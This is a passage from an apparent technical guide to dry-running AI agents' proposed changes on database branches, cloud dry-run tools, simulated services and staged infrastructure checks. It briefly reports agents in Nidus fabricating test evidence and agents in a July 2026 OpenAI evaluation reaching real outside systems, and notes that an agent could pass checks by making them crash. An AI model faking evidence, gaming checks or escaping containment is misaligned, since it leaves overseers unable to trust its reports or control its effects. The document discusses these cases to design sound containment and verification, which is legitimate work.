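Copying all the files of a large database takes too long, so the database needs its own method of branching. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database through copy-on-write in the file system, but only after everyone else has disconnected from it, which rules out most production databases. Neon and Dolt can branch a database while people are using it.

BranchBench tests whether such systems can keep up with agents. It uses a database of warehouses, customers, stock and orders. Each simulated worker creates a branch, changes its data or table layout, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. This is close to a dry run, except that many branches stay open so workers can build on them. The benchmark has five workflows, each limited to two hours.

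| Workflow | Steps in total | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | all |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

In the tree search, each step tries a change on top of an earlier promising state, so the number of live branches keeps growing. Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 active branches. When a step failed because it needed another branch, the benchmark recorded the failure and moved on. Neon's score of 33 therefore mostly reflects this quota, which DAPLab says Neon describes as a soft limit. Dolt had no such quota, but its queries kept getting slower, and it had completed 170 steps when time ran out.

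Neon and Dolt have opposite strengths because they store branches differently. Neon marks the point in the database's change log where the branch begins, then starts a separate server for it. Starting the server takes time, but the branch then has its own processor and memory, so queries run quickly. Dolt stores the data as a tree of small pieces, and a new branch is just another pointer to the top of the tree. Creating the pointer takes almost no time, but each query has to traverse the tree, and all the branches share one server.

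Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them, but Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower, especially for queries over a range of rows. With only one branch in use, neither system slowed down as the number of idle branches grew. When many branches were in use at once, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four branches, while Neon's kept rising up to its limit of 20.

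The comparison is somewhat uneven because Neon ran as a remote service and Dolt ran on the researchers' own server. Network delays account for part of Neon's slow branching and explain why Dolt looked up single rows faster. Still, a system like Neon seems better for testing a single large migration whose checks scan whole tables, and one like Dolt for many small proposals with light checks.

The trade-off may not be permanent. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a branching layer for MatrixOne, a database that never overwrites stored data. A branch begins as a copy of the list of stored pieces, so cloning a 100-gigabyte table took 0.2 seconds and about 300 kilobytes, compared with 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes for a full copy. The system can also list the rows that differ between two branches, so a check can examine exactly what a proposal changed.

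Git4Data ran four BranchBench workflows 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt. It finished a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, which Dolt did not finish in two hours. However, most of the researchers work for the company that makes MatrixOne, and they did not include Neon in the comparison. Their tree search had 5 agents taking 20 steps each, so it does not show that Git4Data would finish the 1,000-step version. Branching also can't speed up a proposal that rewrites a whole table, as repairs do in the failure workflow. The running time of that workflow grew 13-fold when the data grew tenfold.

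### Personal data and secrets in the copy

A copy protects the original from damage, but anyone who can read the copy can read what the original contained. This is also true of a copy-on-write branch, which may take up only a few kilobytes and still give access to every customer record.

Hiding individual records does not always keep them private. Ang and colleagues at Columbia describe an agent that is allowed to see only totals of travel expenses. It asks for a department's total, then for the total without one employee, and subtracts to find that employee's expenses. The researchers propose rules on where data may flow, which the database enforces as it runs each query. Such rules added almost no time in five database systems, but detecting this combination of queries requires tracking what the agent has already learned, which is still a research problem.

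The simplest protection is a partial copy that leaves out whatever the proposal and the checks do not need. Testing E1 against R1 to R4 requires no customer records. If a check needs records, a sample may be too small to reveal the problem. Suppose a proposal requires every e-mail address to be unique, and two of a million customers share one. A random 1% sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both, so the proposal would almost certainly pass on the sample and then fail on the real database.

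A masked copy keeps all the records but replaces names, addresses and other personal details with invented ones. The replacements must preserve whatever the checks depend on. If every customer gets the same placeholder address, a check that addresses are unique fails even when the real data would pass. If the invented names are all short, a proposal to limit names to 30 characters passes even when some real names are longer. Even after masking, a birth date and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

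Masking every new copy would rewrite much of the data and lose the speed of copy-on-write. An organisation can instead mask the database once and branch from the masked copy for each dry run. The masked copy then needs regular updates, or the checks will run on old data.

Passwords and access tokens are harder to remove. In DAPLab's example of a useful point to branch from, the agent has logged in to a test service and has a browser session open. A checkpoint of that session includes the login, and a token could be anywhere in the saved memory. A copy with a production password could also reach the production system. Starting the program afresh with credentials that work only on test services is safer, but it loses the time saved by copying a running program.

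Disposable copies may outlast the dry run too. Dolt keeps the history of deleted branches, Git4Data keeps any data that a named snapshot refers to, and DeltaBox writes process memory to disk. If a customer asks a company to erase their data, deleting it from the live database may leave copies in several of these places. So each disposable copy needs an expiry date and a procedure that removes the stored data as well as the branch's name.

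Where the copy is stored can also matter. If R4 exists to keep customers' data in eu-1, a dry run of E2 that copies the real database to eu-2 has already done what the rule was meant to prevent. Using invented data would avoid this, and the dry run could still test whether the service starts in eu-2.

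## Keeping a dry run from affecting anything outside the copy

Software running on a disposable copy can still affect the outside world, and deleting the copy doesn't undo those effects. Suppose a dry run of E1 and E2 starts the service in eu-2 with invented data. At startup, the service may e-mail the engineer on duty as usual. If a check places a test order and the copy holds the real payment password, the payment company charges a real card. The extra replicas count towards the cloud account's quota, so a colleague's real deployment may fail. Error messages from the trial may reach the production log and set off an alarm.

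Some effects are also delayed. If the service puts a job in a queue it shares with production, a production machine may run the job after the copy is deleted.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records everything an agent does in a trace similar to Git's history. Each effect in the trace is classed as reversible, compensable or irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the same three classes, plus one for actions that only read.

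| Class | Definition | Example | In a dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | an inverse action restores the earlier state exactly | creating a file | allow it on the copy |
| Compensable | a second action makes the outcome acceptable without erasing the first | booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | block or replace it |
| Irreversible | nothing makes up for it at a reasonable price | a settled payment | block or replace it |

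Researchers disagree about how to classify e-mail. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts it as irreversible, because the sending system cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Waghmare and Sufi also put messages to outsiders in the strictest of their five classes. The distinction matters much less in a dry run than in real work. A correction may be good enough in real work, but an agent that tried ten versions of a proposal in a dry run would send ten e-mails and ten corrections.

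Undoing an action may leave something behind, even when the action has an obvious inverse. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic row numbers in SQLite, a small database system, and then dropped it, but an empty internal table remained. Discarding the whole copy avoids such leftovers.

It can be hard to tell which class a tool belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. They put 333 in the mildest class, for calls that only read, and 115 in the strictest. Developers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, 118 had hints that implied a different class from theirs, including 33 whose hints implied a milder one. But Waghmare and Sufi's own labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them,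 mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others were stricter.

It is easy to mistake a call that has side effects for one that only reads. An AI suggested treating a browser's search tool as read-only, missing an option that saves the results to a file. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads, but it can call a function that writes. Fetching a web page can give away data included in the address. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any call it does not recognise in the strictest class, which is a sensible rule for dry runs too.

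Most agent systems offer little help with undoing effects afterwards. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works exposed any rollback mechanism. Yu and colleagues suggest that Shepherd's labels would let an outside controller stop irreversible effects before they happen, but they list this as future work and their main experiments did not test it.

### Kubernetes' server-side dry run

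Kubernetes has a well-documented way to handle side effects. Every change to a cluster goes through its API server, and Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry run, set the goal of making the response as close as possible to that of a real request. For E1, it works like this:

1. The agent sends the usual request to set r to 3, with an extra parameter that marks it as a dry run.
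2. The server fills in any missing fields with default values.
3. Programs called admission controllers may alter the request, for example by adding a setting that the organisation requires.
4. The server validates the result, and further admission controllers accept or reject it. An organisation could enforce R2 and R4 here.
5. The storage layer reports success without saving anything.
6. The server returns the finished object, or the error that stopped the request.

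A server-side dry run catches more than the older local dry run, which never contacts the server. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* gives the example of custom resource names, which only the server validates.

A dry run that skips storage can still have side effects through admission controllers. For instance, the quota controller adjusts the available quota when a request arrives. Normally, a background process corrects the figure if a later step rejects the request. A stream of dry runs could overwhelm that process, so in this design the server notifies its built-in controllers when a request is a dry run.

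The server can't control *webhooks* in the same way. These are admission controllers that anyone can write and that the server contacts over the network. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a webhook's developer must declare that it either has no side effects or suppresses them during dry runs. If a dry run would involve a webhook without this declaration, the request fails without the server contacting the webhook.

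Instead of refusing the request, the server could have called the undeclared webhook or skipped it. Calling it might change something outside the copy. Skipping it might let through a request that the webhook would have rejected, and the result would lack any edits the webhook makes. Users might not notice either mistake until later, whereas they would see a refusal immediately, and it changes nothing.

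However, this refusal means that one old webhook covering all deployments blocks every dry run of a deployment, and a frustrated team might go back to making changes without dry runs. The safeguard also depends on accurate declarations, so a webhook that its developer wrongly marked as harmless would still cause its effects.

The server also leaves some values empty in a dry run. A real request to create an object gives it a random unique identifier and sometimes a random name. A dry run would produce different ones, so the server returns neither. If it returned an identifier, an agent might use it in its next command, which would then refer to an object that never existed. The server still fills in the creation time, which is harder to misuse.

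A dry run avoids much of its potential outside effect by stopping early. According to the documentation for Knative, a system for running services on Kubernetes, a server-side dry run starts no containers and contacts no external systems, even to look up the exact version of a program. So this dry run could test R1 to R4 but not whether the third replica starts. The returned object can also be wrong. Red Hat recorded a bug in which the dry run still showed fields that the real request removes.

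### What to do with calls to outside services

A dry run that does start the service needs some way to deal with its calls to other companies' systems.

| Choice | What the program receives | What the dry run can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | an error | everything that depends on the answer |
| Record it without sending | an invented confirmation | a refusal by the real service |
| Use the provider's test endpoint | an answer from the provider's software | differences between test and real accounts |
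| Imitate the service with a program | an answer computed by the stand-in | behaviour that its developer left out |
| Imitate it with a language model | a predicted answer | wrong changes behind a plausible answer |

Blocking the copy's outbound network access is the safest default. But a service that has to contact a licence server before it starts will then fail on the copy, even if it would start in production. That failure isn't evidence against the proposed change, so the result of the startup check is undetermined.

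Recording outgoing messages instead of sending them works well because the program rarely needs more than a confirmation in reply. Checks can also read the recorded messages and catch mistakes, such as a proposal that would wrongly e-mail 40,000 customers, before anything is sent.

A test endpoint is an address where a provider accepts requests without real consequences. A payment provider's test endpoint, for example, might work only with fake cards. A test endpoint usually gives more realistic answers than a home-made substitute, but the test account won't contain the customer's real history and may have different limits from the real account.

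If a service has no test endpoint, a program can imitate it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, provides local mail, web and business services that follow the formats and basic behaviour of real ones. Programs can make actual network requests to them and run into realistic problems, such as an operation that only partly finishes.

Such stand-ins need testing against the original. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested 14 simulated tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. For each interaction, the researchers reconstructed the state before the call and loaded it into the simulator, so that differences in the answers could not come from different starting states. The simulated answers were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline, which tended to return generic errors instead of the server's specific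 codes. Similar wording does not prove that the simulated tool made the right changes, but it was useful to include failures because agents learn a lot from error messages.

Another option is to replay recorded answers. The environment in *ToolOmni* (2026) first looks for a matching call in a collection of real responses, and uses a language model to imitate the service only if it finds none. A recorded answer comes from the real service, but it may be out of date, or wrong if the dry run has changed something. For example, if a program reads a balance, makes a payment and reads the balance again, a simple replay gives the same balance twice.

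### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can also imitate the service. ToolEmu (2023) does this to look for risky actions by agents. Plausible responses are often enough for that purpose, because the researcher wants to know what the agent will try, but a dry run needs the responses the real service would give.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls. It gave each model the current configuration, the call and the tool's code, and asked it to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes. When the call changed nothing, the models almost always predicted the state correctly. When it changed one or two values, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly in 22% of cases, and in 4% when it changed seven or more. In the cases with one or two changes, the model's predicted reply was exactly right 80% of the time. So in at least 58%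 of those cases the reply was right but the state was wrong, and an agent reading only the reply would not have noticed the error.

Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, since an exact answer can depend on the time of the call. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model that predicted states better than all seven. But that model needs the tool's code as well, and someone who has the code can often run the code on the copy instead.

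Newer models do better, though not well enough. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the history of an interaction and asked what the environment would return next. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.6% of the 1,632 tasks, and the next best on 28.1%. Models averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, but 5.1% when it changed objects beyond those it named. Nearly all the tasks in the second group also had long histories by design, which made them harder, and the averages count refusals by four Claude models as failures. Even so, GPT-6 Astra passed only about a third of the tasks that combined a long history with changes to unnamed objects.

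E1 has consequences of this kind. It names only r, but it also changes the total memory, the load on each replica and the monthly bill. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for any service whose state the checks depend on. It is more useful for writing free text, such as a customer's reply to a support message, while an ordinary program keeps track of the state.

### Marking the steps that were not real

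A dry run's verdict can mislead if it doesn't show which results were invented. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) prompts a model to reuse results from a reference conversation if it contains related ones, and otherwise to "generate reasonable results". The agent receives reused and invented results in the same form. That may be acceptable in training, but someone deciding whether to commit a change needs to know which results were invented.

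*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) makes a similar point about the word "replay", which can mean either serving a recorded result or making a new call. A dry run should record which of these happened at each step. Suppose the service also fetches exchange rates and has a check on its prices:

| Step | How the dry run handled it | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Set r to 3 and the region to eu-2 | real change to the copy | R1 to R4 |
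| Fetch the exchange rate | yesterday's recorded answer | the price check |
| Register with the licence server | blocked | whether the replica starts |
| E-mail the engineer on duty | recorded, not sent | none |

The failures of R2 and R4 are reliable here because they depend only on the real change to the copy. The price check holds for yesterday's rate, and the startup check is undetermined. If a later step uses an invented value, that step's result needs the same mark. The software that intercepts the calls should write these marks, not the agent, because agents in Nidus fabricated test evidence.

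The marks should also be visible to the person who approves the change. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate graphical programs. Before a rollback, the interface previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically, so that the user doesn't assume everything will be undone. A dry-run report could similarly list blocked and imitated steps next to the verdict.

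### Testing the containment

Nobody should assume that the containment works just because no one has complained about stray e-mails. One can test it by trying to make effects escape:

1. List everything the tools could affect outside the copy, including other files, shared databases, mail, quotas, logs and scheduled jobs.
2. Replace each real target with a harmless receiver, such as a local mail server, and record its state.
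3. Run a proposal that deliberately attempts every effect on the list. It should include a write through a symbolic link and a job that starts ten minutes later.
4. Discard the copy, wait for the delayed job and compare the receivers with their recorded state.
5. Repeat the test without the containment. Every receiver should now show a change. If one doesn't, it could not have detected a leak in step 4 either.

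The test has to cover every tool, and someone should repeat it whenever a tool is added. Kubernetes' developers test the dry run on each known type of object to make sure they have not missed one.

The comparison in step 4 also has to cover the places where a leak could occur. In 12 runs with files of up to 100 megabytes, Yu and colleagues found that reverting a Shepherd branch restored the working directory exactly. But they compared only that directory, so the test could not have detected a message sent or a file written elsewhere. Their mathematical proofs cover only a small core of the system, not shell commands or the sandbox, where leaks are most likely. When Waghmare and Sufi tested how to undo a Git commit, they compared Git's record of unfinished merges as well as the files, and found that the documented undo command did not restore that record.

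A planted effect tests only a route that somebody has thought of. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached real outside systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The containment should therefore hold even when an agent is looking for a way out. The copy should contain no production passwords, its network should refuse every address not on a short list, and the agent should be unable to change that list.

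## Running the checks and stating the verdict

Once the copy is isolated, the software applies the proposed change to it and runs the checks. Some checks read one file in milliseconds, while others start real servers and take half an hour. The fast ones should run first, because a file with a missing bracket would fail the slow ones anyway.

### Six levels of checking

Most of the published evidence concerns infrastructure code, the written descriptions that tools such as Terraform and CloudFormation carry out. A dry run of this code can go through six levels of checks.

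| Level | What it examines | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | whether a program can read the file | a missing bracket | a misspelt setting |
| Schema | whether each setting exists and accepts the value | "three" where r should be a number | a valid value that is wrong for this service |
| Comparison with current state | what the proposal would create, alter or delete | an edit that would also replace a database | a planned change that breaks a rule |
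| Policy rules | whether the resulting values satisfy the constraints | r × m = 12 | a program that crashes |
| Tests | whether the parts work as expected | a service without permission to read its database | a machine type that eu-2 doesn't offer |
| Live deployment in a throwaway account | whether the cloud provider can build it | the missing machine type | a fault that appears only under real traffic |

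Passing a syntax check is weak evidence that a current model's repair is correct. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on repairing 70 Terraform and Kubernetes files with known security faults. Every repaired file passed the syntax check, but only 32% to 50% of first attempts removed the fault without adding a new one. Asked to fix an unencrypted disk, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public address and left the disk unencrypted.

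A schema check has to use the same software version as the real deployment, because providers rename and remove settings between versions. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) let each generated file set its own version of the AWS plug-in. In the records they kept, 82% of the files used version 6.44.0 and 14% used 5.100.0, so identical code could have passed in one run and failed in another.

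The comparison needs the actual state, which may differ from the last saved description. AWS calls this difference configuration drift, which arises when people change resources outside CloudFormation. If an engineer had raised m to 5 by hand, a comparison based on the saved file would still show m as 4.

The result of a policy check depends heavily on whose rules the dry run applies. Vargas and colleagues scanned the same files with two programs, Checkov and Trivy. When the prompt spelled out the security requirements in detail, 124 of 134 valid files from a Claude Opus model passed Trivy, but only 31 passed Checkov. A report that a change "passed the security scan" should therefore name the scanner and its rules.

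Faults that were in the file before the repair complicate this level. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, found that 83.3% of 96 repairs by a Gemini model removed the targeted fault, but only 10.4% left a file with no faults. Many of the remaining faults probably predated the repair, since the model had been told to leave unrelated parts alone. Chauhan's checker avoids this problem by counting only rules that the original file did not break. But it compares broken rules by name, not by location, so if the original file had one unencrypted disk and the repair adds another, the checker misses the new fault.

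Chauhan also argues that infrastructure code can't rely on unit tests. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) is a counterexample, since it inserts a model's edits into an existing codebase and runs prewritten tests, for instance on permissions and connections between components. But someone has to write those tests, and most infrastructure projects probably have few of them.

Live deployment exposes faults that nobody wrote a check for. AWS's *CloudFormation best practices* recommends examining the file with a static checker first and then using TaskCat, which builds the real resources in chosen regions and reports whether each region passed or failed. For E2, TaskCat would have to run in eu-2, because a result from eu-1 would not show what eu-2 lacks.

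A dry run should normally finish all the checks in a level before stopping because one failed. If it stopped as soon as R2 failed, the agent would fix the memory, run everything again, and only then learn about the region. Stopping early also leaves gaps in the results. Vargas and colleagues scanned only files that had passed validation, and they point out that files with complicated encryption and network logging often failed it, so the scanners never examined some of the files where security mattered most.

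How far up to go depends on the proposal. Changing a descriptive label hardly justifies a live deployment, but E1 justifies one if nobody knows whether the third replica will start.

### Running only the affected checks

Like the incremental check in Nidus, a dry run can use a map of dependencies to skip checks that the proposal could not affect. For the running example, the map lists the values that each check reads:

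- R1 reads m.
- R2 reads r and m.
- R3 reads r.
- R4 reads the region.

E1 changes r, so the software runs R2 and R3. E2 changes the region, so the software also runs R4. It skips R1 because R1 was true before and m has not changed.

The map may be incomplete, however. Suppose eu-2 offers only machines with 2 or 8 gigabytes and the platform silently picks the smaller one. Moving the service there would change m from 4 to 2 and break R1. But the map does not connect R1 with the region, so the software would skip R1 and reuse its old result.

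Comparing the copy before and after the change would show the new m, provided the copy behaves like the platform. This is safer than working out the affected values from the text of the proposal. The software can also build the map by recording which values each check reads, but it has to update the record on every run, because a check may read different values under different conditions. Reusing a result also requires that the check passed on the state that was copied.

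A sensible compromise is to run only the affected checks while the agent is trying out ideas, and all of them before a commit. If the full run finds a failure that the incremental run missed, the map of which checks each change affects is wrong and needs correcting. Running only the affected checks makes more sense for a test suite that takes an hour than for a system like Nidus, whose full check takes seconds.

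### Ground evaluation and solving

Ground evaluation uses only the values in the copy. With m at 4, it reports that R2 and R4 are violated. An agent that then lowers m to 3 to satisfy R2 breaks R1.

Neither report shows that every other value of m also fails. A constraint solver can show this if the software treats m as a variable and fixes r at 3.

| m | r × m | R1: m is at least 4 | R2: r × m is at most 10 |
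|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | false | true |
| 4 to 8 | 12 to 24 | true | false |

No value of m satisfies both R1 and R2. A solver can show this without trying all eight values, because R2 requires 3m to be at most 10, so m can be at most 3, which contradicts R1. The agent must therefore give up the third replica or ask someone to relax a rule.

The answer depends on which values the solver may change. If it may also change r, it can return r = 2 and m = 4, which satisfies every rule by abandoning the agent's edit. If another team controls m, a solution that changes m may be useless. So the request to the solver has to hold fixed the agent's goal and anything the agent isn't allowed to change.

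Solving cannot replace ground evaluation, because a rule that *could* hold may still be false now. For example, *Nidus* has a rule that a delivered feature must list its requirements, code and tests. If every value is left open, a solver finds this rule satisfiable, because it holds in a project that has delivered nothing. Only evaluating the rule on the actual project shows that a delivered feature lists no tests.

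A solver also needs the constraints as formulas. Nobody has a formula for whether the third replica starts, so the only way to find out is to start it. Some formulas are also too hard for a solver, which may run out of time or return "unknown". Nidus avoids this by limiting its obligations to types that software can always decide, such as whether a required field is present or whether components have circular dependencies. But Gorinevski also suggests an obligation that runs a feature's test suite, and a test suite can hang.

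Ground evaluation should run every time, since it works with any check a program can perform. A solver is worth adding for rules about numbers and limits, especially when an agent's fix for one rule keeps breaking another. Any solution the solver finds needs its own dry run, because values that satisfy R1 to R4 in the solver may still produce a service that does not start.

### Pass, fail and undetermined

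The software combines the results of the checks into one verdict.

- **Fail:** at least one check returned false, and neither an invented value nor a fault in the test environment explains the result.
- **Undetermined:** no check failed in this way, but at least one required check has no reliable result.
- **Pass:** every required check finished with a reliable result and was true.

E1 and E2 together fail, whatever the result of the startup check would be. If the agent instead proposes two replicas of 5 gigabytes each in eu-1, R1 to R4 all hold because the total is 10 gigabytes. But if the startup check then runs out of time, the verdict is undetermined.

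A missing result should not count as a pass. The check may have timed out because the replica never started. A value that is not yet known, such as the address a cloud provider will assign, may turn out to break a rule. A dry run also gives no evidence about a step that it blocked or left out. Counting missing results as passes would also let an agent get past any check by proposing a change that makes the check crash.

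Counting them as failures causes a different problem, because the agent may change a correct proposal. Alsaid and colleagues ran Terraform's planning step with invented credentials and no connection to the cloud. Of 68 repaired modules from real projects, 14 reached the plan comparison. When the researchers added scaffolding to the test environment, 45 did. This suggests that the environment, not the repairs, caused more than half of the 54 original failures.

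The dry run should report why a verdict is undetermined, because each cause has its own remedy. A check that ran out of time may need a longer limit. Somebody may be able to supply a missing value, or it may become known during a live deployment. If nobody can get the result, a person has to decide whether to accept the risk.

### What Azure's what-if leaves out

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has a command called what-if that predicts changes to infrastructure without making them. It compares a file written in Bicep, Azure's language for describing infrastructure, with what already exists. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* lists several ways the prediction can be incomplete.

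A Bicep deployment can contain other deployments, called nested templates. The what-if command expands them until it reaches 500 nested templates, 800 resource groups (Azure's containers for related resources) or five minutes of work. It then labels every remaining resource "Ignore", the same label it gives a resource that exists in Azure, is absent from the file and will stay as it is. An agent that reads "Ignore" as "no change" could therefore approve a change that nobody has previewed. The software that reads the output can tell the two cases apart by looking for the resource in the deployment's files. If the resource is there, what-if never examined it and the result is undetermined.

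What-if can also stop early when it can't work out a resource's identity outside a real deployment. In rare cases this removes a whole module and its resources from the results. Recent versions of Microsoft's command-line tools display a warning when this happens, but versions of the Azure command line before 2.75.0 omit the module silently. Resources that a nested deployment loads through a template link also don't appear. A dry run should therefore check the results against a list of expected resources.

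The command also predicts changes that won't happen. It may list a setting as deleted because the file doesn't mention it, even though Azure will restore the default value during deployment. Whenever the file looks up a value with the "reference" function, the command reports a change because it compares the current value with the unevaluated formula. A falsely reported deletion alone could fail a rule that forbids deletions, and an agent could waste several attempts trying to repair a correct file.

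How thoroughly Azure validates a change depends on a setting. By default, Azure checks the syntax, the resource definitions, the dependencies and the user's permissions. The "Template" setting checks only syntax and structure, not whether the resources are available. The verdict should include the setting used for the dry run.

Running what-if normally requires the same permissions as deploying, so an agent that can preview a change can also make it. It would be safer for separate software to hold those permissions, run the preview and pass the results to the agent.

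### CloudFormation's checks before deployment

CloudFormation's change sets originally only listed what would change. In November 2025, AWS added three checks that run when a user creates a change set (AWS, 2025). By July 2026, validation also ran whenever a user created or updated a stack, a group of resources that CloudFormation manages together. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now describes six checks.

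| Check | If it finds a problem | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid settings | stops the operation | change sets and direct deployments |
| Name already in use | stops the operation | change sets and direct deployments |
| Storage bucket due for deletion still holds files | warns | change sets only |
| Change would exceed the account's quota | warns | change sets only |
| Conflict with an existing configuration recorder | warns | change sets only |
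| Container image store not ready for deletion | warns | change sets only |

When an agent deploys directly, CloudFormation runs only the two checks that can block the deployment. If the agent instead creates a change set for E1 and the third replica would exceed the account's quota, CloudFormation still reports that the change set was created successfully, but attaches a warning. Software that reads only the status would count this as a pass. AWS uses warnings here because someone may be able to fix the problem before deployment, for example by emptying the bucket. The proposal should not pass a dry run until someone has fixed the problem.

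Validation also skips more than 200 types of resource, including user accounts, firewall rules, many databases, and services on ECS, an AWS system for running containers. If the service in the running example used ECS, validation could succeed without examining the service's definition. Users can also switch validation off, which AWS suggests when a known false alarm blocks a deployment. If an agent can do the same, the verdict has to show whether validation ran.

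When AWS launched early validation for CloudFormation, it warned that a validated change can still fail to deploy because of resource limits or the constraints of a particular service. The checks are still worth running because they take only a few seconds. According to Classmethod's *CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts*, they should help most with resources that take tens of minutes to deploy or roll back.

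CloudFormation's express mode is another recent option for faster live deployment. According to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces CloudFormation Express Mode for Faster Infrastructure Deployments* (2026), it marks an operation as complete once AWS has accepted the request, without waiting for the resources to be ready. This cuts the reported time to create one type of message queue from over a minute to less than 10 seconds. AWS recommends the mode for AI-assisted development, among other uses. In a dry run of E1, however, "complete" would not show that the third replica had started, so the startup check has to wait and test the replica itself. Deletions are also marked complete before they finish, so resources from one dry run may still exist when the next one begins.

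### How often a change passes one level and fails the next

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how much the early levels miss. Their system, IaCGen, asks a language model for a CloudFormation file and tests it with a format check, a schema check and then a live deployment in an empty AWS account. After each deployment, IaCGen removes everything it created. If a step fails, it sends the error back to the model for another attempt. The benchmark has 153 tasks involving 58 AWS services.

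Of the files that passed the format and schema checks, 42.7% failed on deployment. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are old by now, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the failures may also have occurred because the account was empty. The most common error, 14.7% of the total, was a missing value, often for a network or login key that the user was apparently expected to have already. A user whose account had an existing network could have filled in the value.

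Vargas and colleagues found the same problem with models from 2025 and 2026. Terraform could produce a plan for 73.1% of the valid files from GPT-5.4, 75.6% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.5% from the Claude model. Across the study's seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures occurred because a file declared a variable without giving it a value. Many of these files may have been usable once someone supplied the value, so "undetermined" would describe them better than "fail".

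Deployment success is also weak evidence that a file does what the user asked. Zhang and colleagues had an expert list the required resources and settings for 51 of their tasks. On average, 58.8% of the final files contained all the required resources and 40.5% had all the required settings, but only 25.2% had both.

Their security figures need more care because the text gives several. The introduction states that over 70% of files are secure, but the results table shows that this is the share of individual rules that the files satisfied, 75.3%. The share of files that satisfied every rule was 20.2% if files to which no rule applied are counted as secure, and 8.4% if they are left out. (The text also gives 9.0%, which doesn't match the table.) The 20.2% and 8.4% averages imply that only about 13% of files had no applicable rule, yet counting them as secure more than doubled the apparent success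 rate.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports the results at each check as an agent improves its work. The study used 186 Terraform tasks and three checks in order: validation, planning and a policy specific to each task. It did not include live deployment. Some agents could search Terraform's documentation, and some could also make up to three repairs after seeing the errors. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of files that failed the policy check out of those that reached it.

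| Agent | Passed | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy | Failure rate at policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B alone | 26 | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26% |
| Qwen 7B with search | 85 | 66 | 14 | 21 | 20% |
| Qwen 7B with search and repair | 117 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 13% |
| GPT-4o with search | 131 | 27 | 19 | 9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o with search and repair | 157 | 8 | 7 | 14 | 8% |

Validation failures for Qwen 7B, a small open model, fell from 144 to 43. Most of the drop came from the documentation, and repair only reduced failures from 66 to 43. Policy failures rose from 9 to 17 over the same steps because far more files reached the policy check, but the share that failed there fell by half. For GPT-4o, that share rose slightly, by a few files.

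Most of the policy failures that remained after repair occurred because the task had never mentioned something the policy required, typically a particular name for a resource. When Jouini showed GPT-4o the text of the policies, 11 of the 14 files that had failed the policy check passed. The other three failures came from errors in the benchmark. Two of them involved policies that contradicted themselves, which no file could have satisfied, so ground evaluation would have rejected every attempt. A solver could have found the contradictions before any agent started work.

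## Finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints

When a solver reports only that the constraints conflict, the agent still has to work out which ones. The running example has six candidates, and the main Nidus project has 238 rules before an agent adds its edits. Software can narrow the list by switching constraints off, solving again and checking whether the conflict remains.

### Cores and correction sets

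Some conditions are not open to change, such as that r and m are whole numbers. Call these the *base*, B, and assume that B is satisfiable by itself. Let C be the set of constraints that the software may switch off. An unsat core is then a subset of C that cannot hold together with B, and it is still minimal if removing any one member ends the conflict. Three more terms build on these:

- A **smallest core** is an unsat core with no more members than any other unsat core.
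- A **correction set** is a subset K of C such that B and the rest of C can all hold together.
- A **minimal correction set** is a correction set that contains no smaller correction set.

Removing a constraint never rules out any values, so a satisfiable set stays satisfiable when constraints are removed. Because of this property, called monotonicity, the definition of a minimal core only needs to consider removing one constraint at a time. If every set with one constraint removed is satisfiable, so is every smaller subset.

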